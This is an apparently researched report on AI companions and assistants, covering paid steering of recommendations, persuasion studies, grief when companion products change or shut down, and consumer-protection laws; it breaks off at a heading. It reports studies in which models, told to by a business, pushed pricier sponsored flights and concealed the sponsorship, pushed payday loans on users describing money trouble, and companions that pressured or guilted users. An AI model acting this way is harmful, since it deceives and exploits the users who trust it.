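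It is fair to blame the models less because they were doing what the booking site had asked. A human travel agent might do the same if the boss suggested it, and businesses may reasonably promote some products over others. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily a company can turn a model into a biased adviser than of any hidden preference in the model, but the traveller still pays twice as much. Telling a model to serve only the customer didn't reliably help. With that instruction, GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, for reasons the researchers did not establish.

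Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of which were not in the original study. Those ten recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and all ten recommended it more often to richer users. Two older OpenAI models recommended it 53% of the time.

The percentages depend on how researchers score the replies. Both teams used a language model as the judge, and Maier and colleagues tried three judges on the same 1,000 replies. One classified 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, and another classified 71% that way. The judges' results differed even more on whether a reply had concealed the sponsorship. The finding that many models can be steered this way is therefore much more reliable than any model's exact score, including the 65% for concealment.

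Maier and colleagues also told models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high cost, and then had a user describe serious money trouble. The two OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender or loan in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include a few warnings against the loans, probably under 2%. Someone who relies on a companion for comfort may well tell it about money trouble.

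### Asking for a comparison

Maier and colleagues almost eliminated the steering by adding a one-sentence user request to put every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With that request, the ten newer models recommended the sponsored flight 1% of the time instead of 47%, and the two OpenAI models never recommended it.

The paper's title presents the table as the protection, but the request also told the model to choose by price. A separate request with the same rule but no table cut the rate to 2.4% for the ten models and 6.5% for the OpenAI ones, so most of the protection seems to come from telling the assistant how to decide. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at about 20% for the ten models.

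This advice is useful for buying a flight but less so for a novel or a birthday present, where the cheapest acceptable option is rarely what the person wants. It also works only on the options the assistant has. If Alexa names three kettles and leaves out a cheaper one, a table of the three won't show it. People also have to suspect a problem before they think of asking, and few of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers suspected one.

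### What good advice is worth

A good short list can greatly help a shopper with limited time and 50 nearly identical kettles to choose from, a point Qiu and Mei make in an otherwise critical paper. An assistant can turn a vague wish into a search, summarise reviews and find products the person would never have come across. For someone who struggles with small print or can't easily use a website, ordering by voice or text may make it possible to shop without help.

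Salvi and colleagues found that people who chose a book in a chat were more satisfied with the experience than people who used search. But they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it, so they may have enjoyed the conversation without making a better choice.

A paid recommendation can still be a good one. A sponsored kettle may be the best one, and a small company may have no other way to reach buyers. The user loses when the payment changes the recommendation to something worse or more expensive. An outsider could check for this by asking the same assistant the same question with and without the sponsorship and comparing the answers, but companies rarely give the access needed.

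### Does a bond make steering stronger?

People take recommendations from friends, so someone attached to an assistant might follow its advice more readily. But they might also resent the assistant for trying to sell them something, as they might resent a friend who did the same. Experiments on friendly assistants provide little evidence that warmth alone makes people easier to persuade.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to judge a fictional city's budget for a flood barrier. Participants first read an expert recommendation and then talked to an assistant that argued against it. The assistant was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. Some neutral and some warm versions also explained their points using the participant's job or hobbies. All versions made the same arguments.

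The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth and references to the person's background each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale when used alone, but with both it was about as persuasive as the neutral version. People's decisions did not differ detectably between the groups. In every group, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, so people apparently don't need to feel any warmth from an assistant to follow it.

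But this evidence comes from one short conversation with an assistant that says "Great question", not from a relationship, and no one was buying anything. Early reactions may even be misleading. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that Americans rated chatbots that behaved like companions as slightly less likable and less trustworthy than ones that didn't. Claims about a relationship with the user put people off most consistently. But a dislike of such claims from a chatbot they don't know is weak evidence of how people would react to a companion they had chosen and talked to for a year.

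An assistant may persuade people more by using what it knows about them than by adapting how it talks. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular order, and ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't. Matching its style to their personality had no reliable effect. The tailored arguments didn't make people trust or like the AI more.

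This seems to contradict the flood-barrier experiment, in which references to a person's background made the assistant less persuasive. Relevance probably explains the difference. A gardening analogy adds nothing to the case against a flood budget, but a person's need for a steady income directly affects which stock they should prefer. A companion product that remembers months of conversation has plenty of relevant details to use.

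A bond could therefore strengthen steering indirectly by getting people to reveal more. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated their comfort with sharing personal information with the chatbot at 68 out of 100 on average. Warmer versions raised this by 2.5 points and personal conversations by 6.7. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that a company could use what people reveal to make its arguments more persuasive. Each step has some experimental support, but neither team tested the whole sequence, and the stock experiment involved a ranking rather than an investment.

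Kirk and colleagues also come closest to measuring whether people follow the advice of an assistant they know well. Their measure of reliance combined acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Warmer versions raised reliance by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, a small effect. People who talked about personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew over the month. The difference may be due more to the topics than to closeness, since advice about a difficult sister gives people more to act on than a debate about government policy.

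### Intentions and purchases

Liking an assistant, intending to buy what it suggests and paying for it are different outcomes. A survey could easily find that people who feel close to a voice assistant say they would shop through it. That wouldn't show that closeness leads to purchases, since people who enjoy gadgets may report both, and respondents don't have to buy anything. Even people who have chosen a product may place little value on it. In the book experiment, more than 60% picked a sponsored book, yet most people in that group preferred $1 to the book they had picked.

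Studies of real behaviour have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which advertising matched to people's personalities increased purchases. They also cite a study in which a chatbot's personality changed how trustworthy it seemed but not how much people gave to charity. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people who found a persuasive chatbot warmer also donated more. That result is a correlation, and generous people may simply describe others as warm.

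None of these studies tracked whether people who had become attached to an assistant bought more sponsored goods. Salvi and colleagues list this gap among their limitations and suggest that repeated use could either build trust or make people more sceptical. Qiu and Mei note that research and commercial practice have concentrated on product mentions, while how assistants slowly shape someone's preferences over many conversations remains poorly understood. The claim that companies can turn affection into sponsored sales is plausible, but so far it is an inference.

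Attachment could raise sponsored sales without making any single recommendation more persuasive, because attached people may use the assistant more. In the book experiment, a persuading model produced about 39 more sponsored choices per 100 than search did. If that held for everyday shopping, someone who asked the assistant about two purchases a month would make about one extra sponsored choice every five weeks, while someone who asked about ten would make nearly four extra a month.

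Researchers could measure both effects by extending Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warmer and colder chatbots to several months and letting people shop with their own money. The study would need about 1,450 shoppers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sponsored choices from 61% to 66%. A retailer could make a rougher comparison using its own records of how often each household talks to the assistant and what the household buys afterwards.

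## When the company changes, prices or ends the companion

Leaving a companion after a year of conversation is harder than ignoring a shopping assistant that once made a bad recommendation, and this gives the companion's maker power long after the sale. Most companion products need the company's servers to hold a conversation, so the company can change or stop them at any time. Users usually can't move a companion's memories to another product, and a competitor with a cheaper or cleverer companion still can't sell them the one they are fond of.

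### The cost of leaving

What a user gives up by leaving can be written as a sum:

Switching cost = lost features + lost history + grief

When a company changes or ends a companion, users can lose features they paid for, including unused subscription time and clothes bought for a character. They can also lose their history with the companion, which is everything it remembered, and they may grieve for the companion itself.

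In a hypothetical example, someone pays $20 a month for a companion, and a rival offers an equally good service at the same price. The user values the features they would lose by switching at $30 and the history at $60, and would pay $150 to avoid the grief of leaving. Switching therefore costs them the equivalent of $240. If they expect to use a companion for two more years, that comes to $10 a month, so the company can raise its price to nearly $30 before it makes sense for them to leave.

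A worse privacy policy works the same way. Suppose the company starts using conversations to choose ads, and the user would pay $6 a month to prevent this. They stay, because $6 is less than the $10 loss from switching. If the company also raised the price by $5, they would leave, because the total of $11 would exceed that loss. A tool that moved the whole history to the rival would reduce the $10 to $7.50, but the grief would remain if the new companion seemed like a stranger.

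A company that raises everyone's price may drive away new and casual users, who have almost nothing to lose by leaving. It can instead charge for what attached users want most. Replika charged users to choose a relationship with their companion, such as partner or spouse, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). A subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Lifetime subscribers avoid price rises, but the company can still change the companion.

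Competition could return some of this money to users, because companies that expect loyal customers have a reason to charge them less at first. But new users would have to foresee how attached they will become, and some people don't notice their attachment until they are about to lose the product.

### Replika's update

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had welcomed a user's advances now answered "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version.

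De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 after, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the time of year or a general dislike of updates probably doesn't explain the increase.

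Posts containing mental-health terms rose from 4 (about 1 in 770) to 63 (about 1 in 150). The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the writer's Replika, and 40 to losing the companion altogether.

This is good evidence that some people grieved, but it doesn't show how many. The posts came from 3,784 people, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users. Those who didn't mind the change had little reason to write. Attachment didn't make everyone accept the change. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and the company, which gained most of its customers by word of mouth, partly backed down.

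In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. Losing Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The ratings were predictions, and the researchers recruited through Replika's official channels, where devoted users are likely to gather.

Users can feel a sense of loss even when an update improves their companion. In an experiment with 302 users of companion apps, people who imagined an update that made their companion better at understanding language rated their mourning at 21, compared with 14 for no change. The rating was 40 when the improved companion could also be in love with more than 600 other users. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) notes that De Freitas and colleagues have since studied the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a second natural experiment and found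 further evidence that people can experience a major update as the loss of a relationship.

### Jibo and Moxie

Jibo was a talking household robot whose maker failed despite raising $73 million in venture capital. The investment firm SQN Venture Partners bought the company's assets in late 2018, according to *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019). Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* reports that SQN kept the servers running for a while, but updates stopped and the servers began to malfunction. In March 2019, some owners found a new menu item called "Goodbye". When they pressed it, the robot told them the bad news about its servers.

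One owner had been thinking of moving Jibo to an empty guest bedroom because it interrupted her conference calls. "My heart broke," she said in WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’*, comparing Jibo to an annoying dog she realised she had loved all along. If her experience is common, people choosing a product will underestimate how hard it will be to switch away from it.

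Moxie was a $799 robot for children aged 5 to 10. In late 2024, its maker, a start-up called Embodied, announced that it was closing because an investor had failed to provide promised money. Moxie's conversations depended on a language model in the cloud, so they would end when the company closed. According to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*, Embodied's chief executive said that some parents had offered subscription fees "far above" anything the company had considered. This is the most direct sign that attachment could support a higher price, although parents may promise more during a crisis than they would keep paying each month.

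Sara Harrison reported on these families in MIT Technology Review in August 2026. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Lucas Rowlands, 2026) quotes a passage describing a child wailing "I don't want her to leave" in a TikTok video and a parent writing that their autistic child was devastated. Harrison's report also covers why families buy such robots, including research suggesting that they can help children practise social skills.

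The children's distress looks real, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram for videos about Moxie's shutdown. Their 280 results included only 11 different videos directly tied to it, although Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. Parents are unlikely to film a child who isn't upset, so the videos can't show how most children reacted.

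### Thirty disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 cases from across the industry, between February 2023 and May 2026, in which a company changed, restricted or ended a companion that people were using. The company withdrew the service, character or model altogether in 11 cases, gave no adequate notice in 20, and offered no practical help, such as a refund or a way to export conversations, in 22.

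Some changes affected how people could use the companion more than the companion itself. Chai, for example, experimented with limiting visible chat history to the last 14 days, which annoyed users who liked to return to old conversations. It also introduced usage limits and blocked free use in some countries, and people first learned of these restrictions mid-conversation.

Safety or legal compliance was a reason in 15 of the 30 cases, and commercial reasons played a part in 11. Character.ai barred under-18s from open-ended chat in 2025 to protect them, although the change distressed some of them. A company's power to change or end a companion can therefore benefit users too, and a rule against using that power would also preserve harmful companions.

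Do and colleagues had enough Reddit data to study 19 of the 30 cases. They ran 7.1 million posts and comments through software that detects signs of distress, and adjusted for trends in three unrelated communities. When a disruption began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds for stress by about 6%. If 20 posts in every 1,000 had expressed anxiety before, about 22 would do so afterwards. Suicidal expression rose by about 11%, but the plausible range included zero.

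These average effects are small, but they cover everyone who posted, including people who had lost little. The software measures language rather than illness, and may misread jokes or role-play. The researchers chose many of the cases because users had complained, so changes that drew fewer complaints probably cause less distress. Together, this study and the Replika study are better evidence than the Moxie videos that disruptions upset people, but neither followed individuals to see how long their grief lasted.

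### What makers promise

For *Promises, Promises* (2025), Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues bought four social robots: Eilik ($139), Miko 3 ($250), Vector 2.0 ($399) and Moxie ($800). They collected 174 claims from packaging, manuals and product pages, and tested 64 of them by using the robots. All but one of those 64 (about 98%) held up at least minimally.

That is a better result than complaints about robots might suggest, but a robot that "minimally" works as advertised, by responding to a face or playing a game, can still be frustrating to own. The 168 customer reviews the researchers read included complaints about robots that were hard to operate or performed worse than expected.

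The other 110 claims went untested. A few laboratory sessions can show whether a robot tells jokes, but not whether it improves a child's life. heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports that Moxie's website said clinical studies had shown the robot helped children make friends, regulate their emotions and concentrate. Families who bought it for those reasons needed it to keep working for years.

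A feature test also can't show whether the product will last. Gunawan and colleagues collected their reviews between January and September 2024, and Embodied, the maker of Moxie, announced its closure a few months later. They had left Jibo out of the study partly because its maker had already made it obsolete. A buyer could have checked every claim on Moxie's box without learning that Embodied would close.

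### A failing start-up or a changeable giant

A large company is less likely to go bankrupt, but it may still drop a product. In 2024 Amazon ended Astro for Business, a version of its household robot that patrolled workplaces, less than a year after announcing it. The robots, which had started at $2,350, stopped working on September 25. Amazon could afford to keep them running, but in an internal email published by GeekWire, the executive in charge said the company wanted to concentrate on robots for the home.

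Amazon also ended the Astro Secure service, which some home users had used for patrols. In 2025, it removed Echo owners' option to process speech on the device. Neither change produced documented grief like that over Moxie, but both show that a company can remove a function from a machine already in someone's home.

| | Start-up | Large company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main danger | It runs out of money and the servers stop | It changes the terms, or drops the product for something more profitable |
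| Examples | Jibo, Moxie | Astro for Business, Alexa's privacy setting |
| Ability to pay refunds | Often poor | Good, if it chooses to |
| Conversation data | May pass to whoever buys the assets | Stay with a company that may have other uses for them |

An owner can face both risks in turn if a large company buys the start-up, as Amazon did with Fauna.

Robots that don't need a server can keep working for a while after the company stops supporting them. Sony stopped making its robot dog Aibo in 2006 but continued repairs for years. Sony was still in business when it ended the repairs, and the dogs kept working until their parts wore out, according to iFixit's *the saddest repair*. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that some Japanese owners held mourning ceremonies.

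### Remedies that companies have tried

Amazon gave Astro for Business customers a full refund, a $300 credit and a refund for the unused part of their subscriptions. These terms were about as generous as refunds get, and they suited a security robot, but they cover only the lost features in the switching cost, not the lost history or grief. Some Moxie owners also demanded refunds, but the robot's maker couldn't pay for its servers, so it was poorly placed to repay them.

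Former Embodied engineers tried to keep Moxie running with OpenMoxie, free software that replaces the company's servers with a program on the owner's computer. Much of the robot's content still works, including its daily missions and reading activities, although DeSciL's *OpenMoxie* lists some newer modules as exceptions. Owners had to install an update before the servers closed on January 30, 2025, and then set up the software themselves. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* offered no customer support and directed questions to Reddit.

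Aaron writes in *What Happens When Robots Die?* that many families may have missed the update or been unable to finish the setup. It is unclear how many succeeded. Yang and colleagues call the project "damage control", which fairly describes what families received but is harsh on engineers whose employer had collapsed. Releasing the same software a year earlier, with instructions for non-programmers, might have saved far more robots.

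Parents also had to do the emotional work. *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) examined Embodied's announcements and owners' reactions, and found that the company had missed opportunities to prepare families for the last conversations. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five companion-app communities, found that no major platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

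Exporting conversations with a companion is easier than recreating it elsewhere. When Inflection shifted its business away from its chatbot Pi, it gave users tools to download their conversations. The downloads preserve a record, but another model given the same text may behave quite differently. Users of Soulmate, an app that closed after about a week's notice, often tried to recreate their companions on other services. In a survey of 58 Soulmate users cited by Do and colleagues, most experienced the closure as a serious loss, and many as a kind of death.

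Letting users restore the old version addresses the loss more directly. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Their mourning scores averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if the company let them go back to the old version, which was still well above the 8 among people who imagined no change. When nothing had changed, the offer to go back raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. A failed company can't make this offer unless someone keeps the servers running.

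In the Reddit data, the immediate rise in the odds of lonely language was about 49% greater when companies offered no practical help, with a plausible range of 7% to 108%. The gap then narrowed quickly enough to disappear in about ten days. The comparison covers only 19 cases and counts refunds, exports and continued access together, so it can't show which kind of help worked. Companies that help their users may also handle a change better in other ways.

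Advance notice costs a company less than any of these remedies. It had no clear immediate benefit in the Reddit comparison, but Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, especially among the more attached. Notice also gives people time to save their conversations or, in Moxie's case, install an update.

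## Laws and designs meant to protect the user

Amazon gave refunds when it discontinued a workplace robot, but nobody could make Embodied compensate Moxie buyers. Laws can make protection depend less on a company's goodwill, but most new laws on companion products deal with self-harm, children, and telling people they are talking to a machine. Few cover advertising or sales, and most ideas that directly address the conflict of interest are still proposals.

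### Leaving Amazon Prime

Prime membership now includes Alexa+, so the FTC's case over Prime also matters to people who want to stop paying for a companion. In June 2023 the agency accused Amazon of using dark patterns to enrol people who had not meant to join, and of making it hard to cancel. The FTC relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which requires companies that sell self-renewing subscriptions online to explain the terms before taking billing details, get clear consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

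In September 2025 a judge found that Amazon had broken at least one part of ROSCA, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*. Amazon settled a week later. Fortune (2025) reported that it would pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to about 35 million customers, up to $51 each. The average refund is about $43, roughly three months of membership. The settlement equals a little over one day of Amazon's sales in late 2026.

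The settlement also requires Amazon to make cancelling simpler. Amazon admitted no guilt and told AppleInsider that it had already made the changes, many of them years earlier. If so, the order may have added little, though the investigation may have prompted some of them. A good test would be whether a larger share of the people who start to cancel now finish doing so.

ROSCA applies to a subscription for a speaker, robot or toy as it does to Prime. It could matter a good deal here, since Rauh and colleagues found that four of five companion apps did not explain clearly how to cancel. But a simple cancellation page is little help to someone who decides not to cancel because their companion said it would miss them. The law also doesn't cover one-off purchases.

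### European rules on manipulation

The broadest European rule already in force is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it, the directive applies to all traders and covers misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. It therefore covers speakers, robots and toys, and deals mainly with advertising and sales. But it predates advertising based on personal data, and each of the 27 member states has its own version.

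The EU's Digital Services Act bans dark patterns more explicitly, but only on online platforms. The ban also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that do so by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. These bans can apply to robots as well as apps, but only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Selling someone an overpriced kettle wouldn't meet that threshold, but draining their savings over a year might. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that lawmakers did not have relationships with chatbots in mind when they wrote the Act.

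The Digital Fairness Act would fill several of these gaps. The Commission published the proposal on November 11, 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", whatever the trader's business model. The Commission could add to a list of banned designs without a new law.

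Two changes to definitions may matter more for companion products than the ban itself. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. A plea that keeps someone chatting could then break the law even if it sells nothing. The proposal also recognises that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. The circumstances must be serious enough to impair the person's judgment, so a recent bereavement might count, but ordinary loneliness may not.

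The proposal is weaker on advertising. Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profile uses sensitive data, such as health data. In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred an option that included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the published text leaves this out. A company could therefore still target adults with ads because they are lonely, unless the information counted as health data or another rule applied.

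*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Act would also require an off switch for addictive features. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that the Act leaves too much of the work to users. Alexa's history supports this objection, since very few customers used the option to process speech on the device, though only three models had it. Having addictive features off by default would protect far more people than providing an off switch.

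The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Amazon, at its current rate of sales, the maximum would be about $48 billion, or 19 times the Prime settlement. The impact assessment forecasts that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU. This forecast is not yet evidence that the rules work.

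### American laws on companion chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. A robot or a talking toy can fit this definition.

Smart speakers are harder to classify. The law exempts a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant only if the assistant neither sustains a relationship nor produces replies likely to stir emotions. The law firm ZwillGen reads the narrow exclusions as a sign that the law applies whenever a system can serve someone's emotional needs. An older Echo that sets timers is probably exempt, but Alexa+ probably isn't, because it remembers conversations and has a fuller personality. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New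 Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that such judgments may be subjective.

The law requires companies to tell users that a companion is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. Companies must also have a protocol for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take steps against sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law has no rules on advertising or sales.

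The disclosure probably does little to reduce attachment, because people become attached to companions they know are machines. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide already knew it was a machine. The three-hour reminder will rarely appear for most users. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, even the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day. The participants were adults using ChatGPT, however, and the reminder may reach the teenagers who spend whole evenings on a companion app.

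From July 2027, companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will show whether the protocols are being used, but not whether they prevent harm.

People who suffer an injury because a company broke the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives companies more reason to comply. New York's first companion law, in force since November 5, 2025, leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Like California's law, it is mainly about disclosure and self-harm.

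By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require disclosure and a self-harm protocol. Ten give minors extra protection, generally including measures against emotional manipulation and rewards that maximise use. Miko 3's daily gems look like the kind of reward these rules are meant to stop. Connecticut's law goes further and forbids companies to offer minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

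Washington's law comes closest to dealing with relationship-based sales. According to IAPP, it restricts companions from asking minors for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The rule wouldn't have helped the participant in Chen and Hiniker's study who used up her messages winning back her companion and then had to pay for more, because she was an adult.

Utah also restricts advertising, but in a law on mental health chatbots. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists the law as covering ads inside conversations and the sharing of chat logs for advertising. A company that sells its robot as a friend rather than a therapist can probably avoid the law.

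| Law in force or enacted | Speakers, robots and toys | Advertising or sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROSCA (US) | Any with a subscription that customers buy online | Sign-up, billing and cancellation |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | All | Both |
| AI Act, Article 5 (EU) | Any that use AI | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| SB 243 (California) | Those that sustain a relationship; basic speakers are exempt | Neither |
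| HB 2225 (Washington, from 2027) | Similar definition to California's | Purchases that minors make to keep the relationship |
| HB 452 (Utah) | Mental health chatbots | Ads in conversations and sharing of chat logs |

New York and California both added to their laws in autumn 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that New York's new law bans a dozen types of "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s from January 1, 2027. Penalties could include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that companies will also have to check users' ages and then delete the age data.

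California now requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. It also passed limits on children's chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The audits may be more useful than the session limits, because outsiders otherwise can't see a chatbot's instructions or training.

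Some legislators want to keep chatbots out of toys. By late August 2026, a California bill to do this (SB 867) had passed one chamber, and a similar New York bill (S 9408) had passed both. In Congress, the House had passed a bill with three-hour reminders, and two Senate bills had cleared committee. One of the Senate bills, the Youth AI Privacy Act, lists "prolonged engagement" and "deceptive advertising" in its findings on harms to minors (U.S. Congress). States can also use general consumer law. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

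These laws face serious objections. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age checks and bans copy ineffective social media rules, and prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards. Parental controls don't help lonely adults, however. Some of the rules may also conflict with constitutional protections for speech. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* raises this question about repeated disclosures during conversations.

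Exemptions can weaken these laws too. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to word state laws to exempt some key products. An exemption for general assistants would leave a large gap, because most of the British adults who told Kirk and colleagues they had turned to AI for company or support had used assistants such as ChatGPT.

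### Limiting memory

The European Commission's other proposal, the KIDS Act of September 17, 2026, addresses an earlier step, attachment itself. If minors can use a companion or general chatbot, Article 14 would require its maker to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, these systems could not reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations.

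Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message seems harmful, but months of them may lead the child to rely on the companion. If the companion forgot past conversations, it would feel less like someone who knows the child. Rahman and colleagues found that arguments fitted to a person's circumstances were more persuasive, so forgetting should also make it harder for the companion to steer the child.

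But a companion that forgets could miss a warning sign, such as a child mentioning suicide the night before, so the proposal allows memory where safety requires it. Someone has to decide which remarks to keep, and a company could be tempted to keep too many.

There is no direct evidence yet that limiting memory reduces dependence. To test this, researchers could randomly assign families to toys with or without memory for a few months. Roeingh also notes that the article doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot warm and agreeable without memory.

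### Inquiries and fines

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million under the EU's data protection law. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that inadequate age checks were among the reasons. The fine came to about €2 for each of the roughly 2.5 million active users Replika had when the authority issued its first order in 2023. Data protection law covers any device that handles personal data and limits the use of that data for advertising, but it doesn't generally stop a companion from recommending something overpriced.

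The authority's 2023 order also led to the abrupt update that some Replika users grieved over. Regulators could reduce such harm by giving a company time to warn its users, unless the danger is urgent.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they protect children. Any company that profits from attachment should be asked the first question, but the FTC left out Amazon and the makers of robots and toys. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. Such studies are slow (one on social media took almost four years), and this one doesn't appear to have produced a public report yet. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*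 describes a separate investigation.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty legally requires a company to put users' interests before its own when it handles their data or advises them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that some online companies should be "information fiduciaries". Fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, must act in the interest of the people who trust them. Patients and clients reveal information that could hurt them if misused, and they usually can't judge the quality of the advice they get. Balkin thought users of online services were in a similar position, but he proposed lighter duties for companies than for doctors.

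In 2021 Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty that would bar companies from processing people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust them. A companion product that pressures a user to stay when they say goodbye could break this rule even if the company recorded nothing.

The argument fits companion products better than it fits most websites because a companion, unlike a search engine, presents itself as a friend and invites people to confide in it. Its maker also knows much more than its users do about why it recommends a particular product.

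Lina Khan, who later ran the FTC when it sued Amazon over Prime, and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in 2019. Company directors already have duties to the corporation and its shareholders. A doctor can earn a living by treating patients well, but a company that sells targeted advertising earns more by using people's data in ways they might not want. Khan and Pozen argued that such a company couldn't be loyal to both its shareholders and its users, and that a duty weak enough to avoid the conflict would change little. They also feared that the idea would distract from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model itself.

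Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. A toy company's shareholders can't demand that it use poisonous paint because it is cheaper. This answers the legal objection well, but the financial conflict remains. A company that depends on advertising will look for the narrowest reading of "best interests", and courts may take years to correct it.

The duty would therefore work better with specific rules. One rule could forbid a companion from recommending a $50 kettle that pays a commission when the same kettle is available for $45. Another could forbid it from using a user's remark about grief to choose which product to recommend.

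To comply, the company would need to test what the product recommends, because telling its language model to be loyal wouldn't be enough. When Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to serve only the customer, it still often recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price.

### Changing what an extra hour earns

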